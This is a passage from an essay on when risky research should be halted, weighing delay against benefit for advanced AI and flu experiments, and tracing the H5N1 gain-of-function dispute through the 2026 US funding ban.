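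The formula is crude, since it adds a probability to a benefit without saying what the units are. It also reintroduces the fallacy. For ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes all the water it touches, Koepsell sets R = 100, L = 99 and P = 0. But he says that L rises to 100 if we wait long enough, and then even a benefit of 1 would permit the research. The decision should depend on how soon a rival is likely to succeed, and whether having the discovery first would help anyone defend against it.

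Koepsell mostly wants scientists to restrain themselves and is wary of regulators who police inquiry, but he thinks those who recklessly cause a catastrophe should be legally liable. So he makes a stronger case that scientists can be to blame than he does about when other people may stop them.

### What a halt can cost

The most obvious drawback of stopping research is losing the good it would have done. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, each day of delay would lead to more of them, though nobody could identify which deaths the delay had caused.

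A halt in one place can also move the work elsewhere, as when Walter Gilbert took his experiments to Porton Down. Bostrom worries that a halt on AI would drive development underground or into less cooperative countries. If the halt exempted national security, the work might move from companies to the military, where outsiders could check even less of it.

Researchers may also need to build a technology to learn how to make it safe. They can study today's AI systems, but they can't test one that doesn't exist yet. During a halt, chips and algorithms might keep improving, so when it ended, developers could build something far more capable than anything they had experience controlling.

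An effective halt requires giving somebody the power to enforce it. Sundaram describes earlier work in which Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless, but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom considered remedies including much more surveillance and a global authority capable of decisive action, though he conceded that these might not be desirable overall. Sundaram objects that this makes the choice look like one between strict control and none, when training, funding and the culture of a field also affect what scientists do. These influences don't give anyone the powers of a police state, but they probably wouldn't stop a determined company.

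The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more general objection to precaution. A strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. But stopping research might also cause serious harm, for instance by depriving patients of a new drug. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both doing the research and stopping it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only the risks on one side.

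This is a good objection to "better safe than sorry" as a complete argument. It means that anyone proposing a halt has to count the people the halt would harm. It doesn't rule out all halts, and Sunstein himself accepts a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes.

### What a delay has to achieve

A simple formula counts both sides. Suppose a technology might kill everyone when its builders launch it. N is the number of people at risk, p0 is the chance of killing them if the launch happens now, and pT is the chance after a delay of T years. The technology would save b lives a year. Waiting prevents N(p0 − pT) expected deaths from the launch, and costs the Tb lives that the technology would have saved in the meantime. A delay saves more lives than it costs if:

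N(p0 − pT) > Tb

If N is 8 billion and b is 60 million, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by 60 million/8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If launching today would carry a 10% risk, waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 9.25%. A five-year delay would have to bring it below 6.25%.

The figure of 60 million is a very optimistic estimate of how many lives the technology would save in a year. Roughly that many people die each year from all causes (170,000 × 365 is 62 million), so the figure assumes that the technology would prevent every death from the day it launches. If it prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would break even at 0.075 percentage points. The formula also overstates the number of lives lost by waiting, because the technology would save nobody if it killed everyone. When the remaining risk is 50%, this halves the expected loss. On the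 other hand, the formula leaves out the technology's benefits other than keeping people alive.

The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. Suppose the flu laboratory's whole programme carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape that would kill ten million people, and that spending a year installing separate power supplies for the exhaust fans would halve this chance. The delay would prevent 5,000 expected deaths (10 million × 1/2,000), so it would be worthwhile unless the research could have saved more than 5,000 lives in that year.

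If a delay doesn't lower the risk, then p0 equals pT, the left side is zero, and the delay only loses lives. This could happen if nobody did any safety work during the halt. A permanent ban removes the risk, but the lost benefits keep growing. With the figures above and a 10% risk, a ban prevents 800 million expected deaths, but the lives lost to the ban exceed that number after about 13 years.

Delaying a launch can increase the overall risk if a rival might launch first. Suppose a careful company could cut its risk from 10% to 8% by waiting a year, but there is a 1 in 4 chance that a careless rival would launch first, with a 20% risk. If the company stopped alone, the overall risk would be 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 20%, or 11%, which is higher than if it hadn't waited. If it could persuade the rival to stop too, the risk would fall to 8%, and the delay would be worthwhile.

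Counting future people strengthens the case for waiting. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, but a short delay would take little from people born centuries later. If N were 8 trillion instead of 8 billion, a year's delay would break even by reducing the risk of extinction by 0.00075 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely.

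### What the economic models add

The formula includes only lives, but people also want to be richer and will take some risk for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long they should run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. For them, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. That is less than the 10% gain, so they should take it. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

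The decisive assumption is how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption makes people happier by the same amount, they should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. Jones also tries a common alternative, in which happiness has an upper limit however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the AI carries a 2% annual risk, they shouldn't start it under either assumption, because the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%.

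Longer lives change the result, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once. If there is a ceiling on how happy they can be, they should accept a risk of at most 2% to 5% for faster growth alone, but 25% to 30% if the AI also halves the death rate. Jones finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, since future generations would live longer too.

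Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, so his result does not contradict the case for waiting. If people can wait, future generations keep nearly all the benefit and face less risk. He acknowledges that he leaves out safety work that would make a delay useful. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include safety progress and, after correcting a mistake in the code, reported that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

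*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) is more favourable to going slowly. In its model, a new technology can spread through many sectors of the economy, and nobody knows whether it will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 26%. It is therefore best to adopt the technology in a few sectors first and speed up as confidence grows.

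Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that promises faster growth should sometimes be adopted more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when its benefits will keep growing for a long time, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Private firms adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

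Their result depends on people learning about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology. If the danger shows up only with wide use, waiting teaches them much less. The model also assumes that society survives the disaster and can abandon the technology wherever that is still possible. If the disaster killed everyone, it would not matter how many sectors had held back.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) examines whether science as a whole is still worth doing if it leads to a "time of perils", when dangerous technology raises the annual risk of death. The answer depends mainly on whether pausing science can still postpone the danger. A year of science makes people healthier and richer, but it may also bring the perils a year closer. If it does, and the perils are bad enough, science might not be worth doing. But if the perils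 have already begun, or the discoveries behind them have already spread, a pause gives up the benefits of science without preventing the danger. Clancy finds that science is then always worth doing, unless the perils are certain to kill everyone.

Bostrom's 2026 paper favours haste more than the others do. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill you. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching gives them a longer life on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence raised their remaining years only from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

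Bostrom then lets people wait while the technology becomes safer. In his basic model, the best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

Here r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about three years, and the risk at launch is about 10%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best because waiting reduces it too slowly. If it falls by 90% a year, the best delay is just over a year.

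These delays are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. His model gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. By his own count, the real figure is about 62 million, because most people are still far from old age. With that death rate, the best delay in the example rises from about three years to a little over eight.

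In more detailed versions, Bostrom adds a preference for benefits that come sooner and assumes that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. He also assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. This argument supports stopping at a particular point, and it depends on someone being able to stop there despite competitors.

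All of Bostrom's versions depend on the assumption that only people alive today count. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic, in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, predicted that people would quote the calculation as a general case for speed. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral view all things considered, and was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. Read that way, the paper is useful for showing that delay has victims, but it doesn't show that helping them justifies risking the rest of humanity's future.

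Even people who agree on the estimates may want different things. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, and Jones notes that the poor have more to gain from a gamble than the rich. The models add up these interests, but that doesn't give anyone the authority to choose for the rest. Rozell (2020) argues in *Dangerous Science* that there is no reliable or generally accepted way to value research, and that every risk assessment contains value judgements. He would use such calculations to inform debate and improve the design of the research, but make the decision itself by other methods.

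### Whether a halt can hold

Some people think stopping research is pointless because whatever can be invented will be. Bostrom's careful version of this claim, the "technology completion conjecture", is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg takes the conjecture seriously, but one of his examples shows that "eventually" can mean more than 150 years. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it wasn't built until 1991, though the machining of his time would probably have been good enough. The conjecture gives no dates, so even if it is true, a halt could postpone a dangerous invention by 50 years, which would be very valuable if people spent those years preparing for it.

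Sandberg surveys attempts to stop technologies, which have had mixed results. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please its dairy industry. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code was too easy to copy. A 1996 American law barred federal money for research that harms human embryos, but private and state funders paid for the work instead. Decades of drug prohibition have left drugs widely available while greatly reducing scientific research on them.

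Other attempts did better. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because they require rare materials and difficult engineering, and because governments have pressured each other.

From these cases, Sandberg concludes that a ban can work if the technology needs large, visible facilities, if few people want it, or if one authority can set and enforce the rule. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many authorities. Stopping research is easier than stopping use of the technology, because researchers usually work in the open and depend on funders. By these standards, AI that needs enormous data centres is easier to stop than AI that runs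 on a laptop, but both are hard to stop because they are in demand.

None of the bans Nielsen (2024) examined in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* was perfect, but he argues that imperfect bans can still be useful, just as the locks on his house are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Whether an imperfect ban is good enough depends on the danger. Nielsen quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom accepts imperfect rules for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does only a little damage. But a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

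Countries may also become more willing to stop together. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as AI improves (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). This is plausible if progress is gradual, but a sudden advance would leave little time to negotiate.

Even when nobody can stop a dangerous technology for good, it may be possible to develop protection against it first. This approach, called differential technology development, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make them safer. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages, so European diseases killed far fewer people in the Americas. Speeding up vaccines also requires less policing than holding back every dangerous experiment.

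It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen points out that a shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that had one might be more willing to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early because it could reduce other dangers. So a builder can't show that its work is protective just by describing a threat it might reduce. Someone independent has to assess whether the technology would help defenders more than attackers, and reassess as it changes.

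### When the most optimistic builder decides

If any one of several groups can take a risky step alone, the step may happen even when most of them think it is a mistake. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten laboratories could each create a dangerous virus, and doing so would be a bad idea. Each laboratory studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the benefits outweigh the risks. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a single laboratory.

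The virus gets made in this example because the group that most underestimates the danger acts, even though nobody is greedy or careless. A scientist who finds that other qualified groups have considered the same experiment and refused should therefore suspect a mistake in his own reasoning. To prevent this, the groups can agree to go ahead only if most of them, or a body they all accept, think it is right. They can also share their evidence, although similar training may lead them to make the same mistake.

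The curse supports collective decisions, but it doesn't always support stopping. If each of ten regulators could veto a useful experiment, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, there would be the same 65% chance that at least one would block it. The harm from a wrong veto is usually easier to reverse, since regulators can change their minds next year, whereas nobody can take back an escaped virus or a published recipe. That is a reason to make it easier to stop a risky step than to take one, but not to give everyone a permanent veto.

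### Five tests for a halt

These arguments support stopping research before a disaster if it meets five conditions:

1. The research could cause severe harm that nobody could undo.
2. There is a credible account of how it would do so.
3. The halt would lower the risk.
4. No milder measure would be enough.
5. Those who impose the halt state what would end it.

Most research doesn't meet the first condition. A faulty product can kill people, but its maker can withdraw it and courts can make the maker pay. The special argument for acting early applies to harms such as a pandemic or the permanent loss of control over a powerful AI, where withdrawal and payment come too late.

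A credible account should explain each step from the experiment to the harm and survive criticism from experts who oppose the halt, but it doesn't have to show that the harm is likely. The German court that heard the case against the Large Hadron Collider was right to want such an account. The need for one is greater if future people count, because even an invented risk could then outweigh almost any benefit. If a quadrillion people might live in the future, an invented 1 in a million chance of extinction amounts to a billion expected deaths.

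To show that a halt would lower the risk, its supporters need to say what would happen during it. Researchers might develop a vaccine, test better containment, or learn to detect when an AI is deceiving them. Supporters also need to say what rivals would do, since a halt that binds only the most careful builder can raise the risk. The break-even formula then gives the size of the improvement to ask for, although its inputs will be rough estimates.

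Measures milder than a halt are often available. Rozell recommends redesigning research to reach the same goal in an inherently safer way, as the geneticists at Asilomar did with their weakened bacteria. Sometimes a team can answer its question with a harmless strain, or a regulator can permit the work only at one well-run site. If only one kind of experiment is dangerous, the halt should cover only that kind.

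People who want to halt research should first have to show that the harm would be severe and that their account of it is credible. It then seems fair to require the builder to show that a milder measure would work, since the builder knows most about the project and chose to take the risk. If the builder won't release the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the milder measure is enough, and the case for stopping gets stronger.

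A halt also needs a stated condition for ending, because there will nearly always be a reason to wait a little longer. Bostrom worries that people would put off launching superintelligence each time the date arrived, and never do it. In his model with safety tests, a rule that responds to the results does better than a launch date fixed in advance. The condition should be one that the builder can meet and outsiders can verify. The flu laboratory's halt, for example, could last until an independent engineer has cut the power to one exhaust fan and confirmed that the other keeps running. The team would know what to do next, whereas a halt "until the work is safe" would leave everyone arguing about what counts as safe.

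## Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

The flu laboratory in the earlier examples has real counterparts. In 2011, two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists have argued about such work ever since, and the dispute has led to a halt by the researchers themselves, a three-year pause in American funding, several review systems and, in July 2026, a ban on federal funding.

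### The two bird flu studies

H5N1 is a flu virus that mainly infects birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another, and some virologists doubted that it ever would. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out to learn whether it could. Each team altered the virus and tested it in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Both produced a version that passed between the animals through the air. The teams said that health officials would learn from the results which mutations to watch for in poultry.

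Fouchier described his work at a conference in September 2011, and both teams sent papers to journals. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The teams had already made the viruses, so the board's advice could affect only what other people learned about them.

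The board reversed its advice about three months later, in March 2012, after reviewing revised papers. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February had favoured full publication, and nobody had found a workable way to send the details only to people who needed them. Both papers appeared in full within three months of the vote. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and he did so under protest.

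The leaders of NIH defended the work before either paper came out. In December 2011 Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute, and two colleagues wrote a newspaper article called "A flu risk worth taking". Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against the experiments, objects in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits when they wrote this. He dismisses the benefits too easily. He points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, not H5N1, but that doesn't show that knowing the mutations is useless. His complaint about the order of events is fair, though, because the government commissioned a full study of the risks and benefits only after the experiments had caused an outcry.

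### The researchers' own halt

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily in mammals. The pause lasted a year. In their letter, the researchers maintained that the work was important and that they could do it safely. They wanted time to explain its benefits and their precautions, and to let governments and others discuss the work.

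So the researchers halted their work mainly to explain a decision they thought was right, whereas the geneticists of 1974 had stopped because they were unsure. In a later article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Fauci accepted that supporters of the flu work had a responsibility to address public concerns "thoughtfully and respectfully", but warned that the discussion could delay important experiments.

In January 2013 the researchers declared that the pause had served its purpose and that work could resume in countries that had set conditions for it. The United States had not yet done so. Its government issued a framework for reviewing proposals for such research the next month.

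### How many deaths to expect from one laboratory

Several accidents at American government laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. One laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, another had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these laboratories was trying to make a virus more dangerous, but the accidents made it harder to believe that well-funded laboratories don't make mistakes. That October, the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

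Two months later, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby published an estimate of what was at stake. They considered a laboratory working for one year with a flu virus that could spread between people, at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. They multiplied four numbers:

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the virus | 0.2% | 0.2% |
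| Chance that this infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the world's population infected | about a quarter | about a third |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |

The first two numbers imply a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year that the laboratory will cause a pandemic. With about seven billion people alive at the time, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

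The 0.2% comes from American records, which showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. None of the four was with flu, so the true figure for a flu laboratory might be higher or lower. The 5% to 60% comes from mathematical models of how an outbreak spreads from one person. The death rate is the least certain number. H5N1 has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but doctors may have missed mild cases, and a virus that becomes better at spreading may also become less deadly. Nearly all of the 700-fold gap between the low and high totals comes from the death rate and the chance that one infection starts a pandemic.

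Fouchier replied in early 2015 that records from ordinary laboratories were a poor guide to the risk in his own. His staff handled the virus inside sealed cabinets and wore protective equipment. They had been vaccinated against H5N1, had antiviral drugs available, and could be isolated if something went wrong. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each of these precautions and concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

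Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a pandemic about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years of work, so the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. The gap comes from different estimates of how likely a worker is to become infected and how likely the infection is to spread before anyone stops it. The number of people a pandemic would kill doesn't contribute to the gap, because Fouchier's figure is only a probability.

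Fouchier was right that a well-equipped laboratory should be safer than average. But multiplying the effects of many precautions gives an accurate estimate of the risk only if they fail independently, and one cause can make several fail at once. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the antiviral drug or go into isolation. A vaccine might also work poorly against an altered strain.

The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used for collider risks shows how much a possible flaw in Fouchier's reasoning matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million a year, which is 33,000 times his figure of one event in 33 billion years. This is a hundred times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, so an observer who mostly trusts Fouchier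 can reasonably think the risk is small, though much larger than he calculated.

### What the commissioned study could settle

During the pause, the government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. In a report of about a thousand pages, finished in 2016, Gryphon compared altered viruses with natural ones and worked out which changes would make the same accident much worse. This was useful because it separated a small number of very dangerous experiments from many that added little risk.

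Gryphon could not determine whether Fouchier or his critics were closer to the truth, because it found too few data on how often people in laboratories make mistakes to calculate the absolute chance of a pandemic. Without that number, an experiment that makes an accident ten times worse could add very little risk or a great deal. Better accident reporting would have reduced that uncertainty.

The benefits were even harder to measure than the risks, because nobody knows in advance what an experiment will reveal or whether a government will act on it. Even if the study had measured both the risks and the benefits, that wouldn't have settled who should bear the risk for whose benefit.

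The biosecurity board used the study to recommend extra review only for the most dangerous experiments. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added another layer of review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A health department panel would examine these proposals before NIH decided whether to fund them. The panel was supposed to ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

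The panel answered these sensible questions in private. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the department had approved new flu experiments by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups without announcing the approvals. The government had not published the reviewers' names or their reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel was independent or what had persuaded it.

### From the 2024 policy to the order of May 2025

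The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, while others think the evidence points to an animal origin. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that merged the rules on dangerous viruses with older rules on research that others could misuse. The policy divided this research into two categories. The more dangerous category, work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, needed approval from the department that oversees the funding agency. Federal money could not pay for either category in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

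The 2024 policy was never properly tested. President Trump signed an order to replace it on 5 May 2025, the day before NIH (2025) planned to start collecting the new paperwork for existing grants. The White House complained in a fact sheet that the existing rules lacked "adequate enforcement, transparency, and top-down oversight" (quoted in AllSides, *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research*, 2025). The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for five years, but there were no criminal penalties (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2025).

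In June, NIH told researchers to check their own projects against the order's definition. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, they had 13 days to report any that matched. NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern and suspended its support for the rest.

The administration then missed its own deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out about ten months later, and the projects stayed suspended in the meantime.

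### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date of 20 July, and the government released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for an experiment on a biological agent that meets two conditions. The experiment must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

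- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection;
- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which include damage to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The old rules relied heavily on lists of germs, whereas the new rules cover any microbe or toxin that can do harm. They don't prohibit purely computational work, such as designing a virus with an AI model, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. But they do apply once somebody proposes to make the virus.

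If an experiment might produce one of the outcomes but doesn't clearly have a substantial risk of doing so, the policy treats it as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent body must review such a project before it can get federal money. The researcher and a university committee first write an assessment of the risks and benefits, and a plan for changing the experiment so that it can't produce a prohibited result. The body then makes a recommendation within about 90 days, or 30 in an emergency, and the funding agency decides.

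This body should be more independent than its predecessors, since it doesn't belong to the agency that wants to fund the work. It must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report its recommendations every year. But the funding agencies set it up together, some of its members will be officials, and it can only advise.

Researchers must declare in writing whether each proposal falls under the policy, and keep checking as the work proceeds. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Universities must appoint a responsible official, train their staff every year and check all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and all federal life sciences money for up to five years. According to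 Mondaq, false declarations could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

The policy affects privately funded research only indirectly. A university with federal grants must report privately funded experiments of this kind to its main federal funder each year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop them. A company with no federal money has no duties under the policy, though ignoring it may count against the company if it later applies for federal funding. The U.S. government admits in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

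### Is it too vague?

Lipsitch has argued for stricter control for over a decade. In a *Science* news report (translated into Chinese as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026), he says it is very uncertain how the policy will work in practice and that it could be too lax or too strict.

The policy's text supports him. Whether a project is prohibited or can apply for review depends on the words "substantial risk", which the policy never defines. It defines significant negative consequences as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which is nearly circular. Its opening section rejects the most dangerous research "in any circumstance", yet a footnote to the definition requires weighing the benefits for vaccines and drugs against the harm. A lenient official could use that footnote to approve almost anything, while ordinary work on drug resistance could be turned away by a cautious university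 because of the seven outcomes.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on any research involving infectious disease. Wain-Hobson replies that NIH has no reason to want this, since it pays for such research. That may be true, but vague rules with heavy penalties can deter people even if that isn't the intention. Gronvall's better point is that researchers often do an experiment because they can't predict what it will produce. Under the policy, a laboratory can lose its funding for failing to recognise an unexpected dangerous result.

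According to Huxiu, NIH was still holding up 40 projects from 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so an escape is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, though an experiment that made it resist antibiotics would be more worrying. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves, so stopping them is hard to justify on safety grounds.

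The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for better facilities and training instead. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* also quotes the society's view that worrying experiments are "an extremely small subset" of gain-of-function work. If so, a ban that covered only that subset would stop little research, and the society's objection is strongest against how broadly the ban defines the research it covers.

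Wain-Hobson defends the definition by noting that most of the seven categories resemble a list in an American report from 2004. But that list described experiments that experts should review before anyone did them, and a list of experiments to review can be much broader than a list of experiments to ban.

### The government's reasons and the missing guidance

In the announcement by HHS, the federal health department, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. gave the government's main argument, that it has a duty to protect Americans and "not fund research that could put them at risk". This is a good reason for a funder to be selective, and it needs less evidence than a criminal ban would. Taken literally, though, it would rule out any work with a dangerous germ. Bhattacharya (2026), the NIH's director, is more careful in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.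 He writes that all work with biological agents can carry some risk, and that the aim is to prevent the most dangerous experiments while the rest continue.

Officials also say the policy will make the rules simpler and restore public trust. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls it "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Whether it becomes one depends on agency guidance, which could explain what counts as a substantial risk and give examples.

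Funding agencies have 120 days from the policy's date, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions. Separately, departments have 180 days to issue their own implementation guidance. In early September, NIH's web page of rules, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, still had no specific requirements for carrying out the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Researchers cannot speed this up, and some have been waiting since mid-2025.

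### The five tests applied

The 2014 pause meets the first two tests for stopping research. Nobody can undo the worldwide spread of a flu virus, and the route from an infected worker to a pandemic is easy to describe. The flu strain that reappeared in 1977 probably took a similar route. It was so similar to a strain from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

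The pause's effect on risk is less clear. It stopped new federally funded experiments while it lasted, but it didn't bind other funders or countries. Its lasting value was that it gave Gryphon and the biosecurity board time to work out which experiments needed special review. Agency heads could exempt urgent work, so the pause was milder than a complete halt, although it initially covered some MERS research that had little to do with making a more dangerous virus. The government stated what would end the pause but was slow to meet that condition, taking three years, and the resulting review turned out to be secret.

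The break-even formula shows why the two sides couldn't agree. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, stopping one laboratory for a year prevents 2,000 expected deaths, so the pause was worthwhile unless the laboratory's work would have saved more lives than that in the year. On Fouchier's figure, the work adds only about 0.04 expected deaths a year even if a resulting pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people, so almost any benefit would justify it.

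The 2026 prohibition also passes the first two tests for viruses that could cause a pandemic. For other germs it goes too far, since its examples of significant harm include a surge in hospital admissions and lost trade in a farm product. These harms are serious, but people can recover from them. The ban's effect on the risk depends on whether the experiments stop or move to private funders and other countries. Virologists aren't racing to sell a product, so they have less reason to move than AI companies would, but the government doesn't yet have power over those who move.

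The policy makes researchers redesign borderline projects, which is milder than banning them. It allows no such alternative for prohibited projects, however good the laboratory. A ban without exceptions may be right for a transmissible H5N1, if no precautions can be trusted enough, but it is harder to defend for a plant disease.

The prohibition fails the last test because it has no condition for ending. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the text doesn't specify what evidence would change it. That evidence ought to include a safer way of doing an experiment, or reliable accident records showing that infections are much rarer than Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed.

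### Who knew beforehand, and who could refuse

The public was told almost nothing before the 2011 experiments. NIH approved the grants, and the universities' biosafety committees examined the precautions. Any of these bodies could have refused, but people living near the laboratories had no part in the decision and mostly learned of it from the news once the viruses existed. The biosecurity board could at least have asked hard questions, but it saw the work only when it was ready to publish.

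The researchers explained their work at length during the 2012 halt, and the 2014 pause led to public meetings and a published study. These gave outsiders reasons and some evidence about the field as a whole. But when the health department approved particular experiments under the 2017 rules, it again didn't tell the public, who learned of the approvals from journalists.

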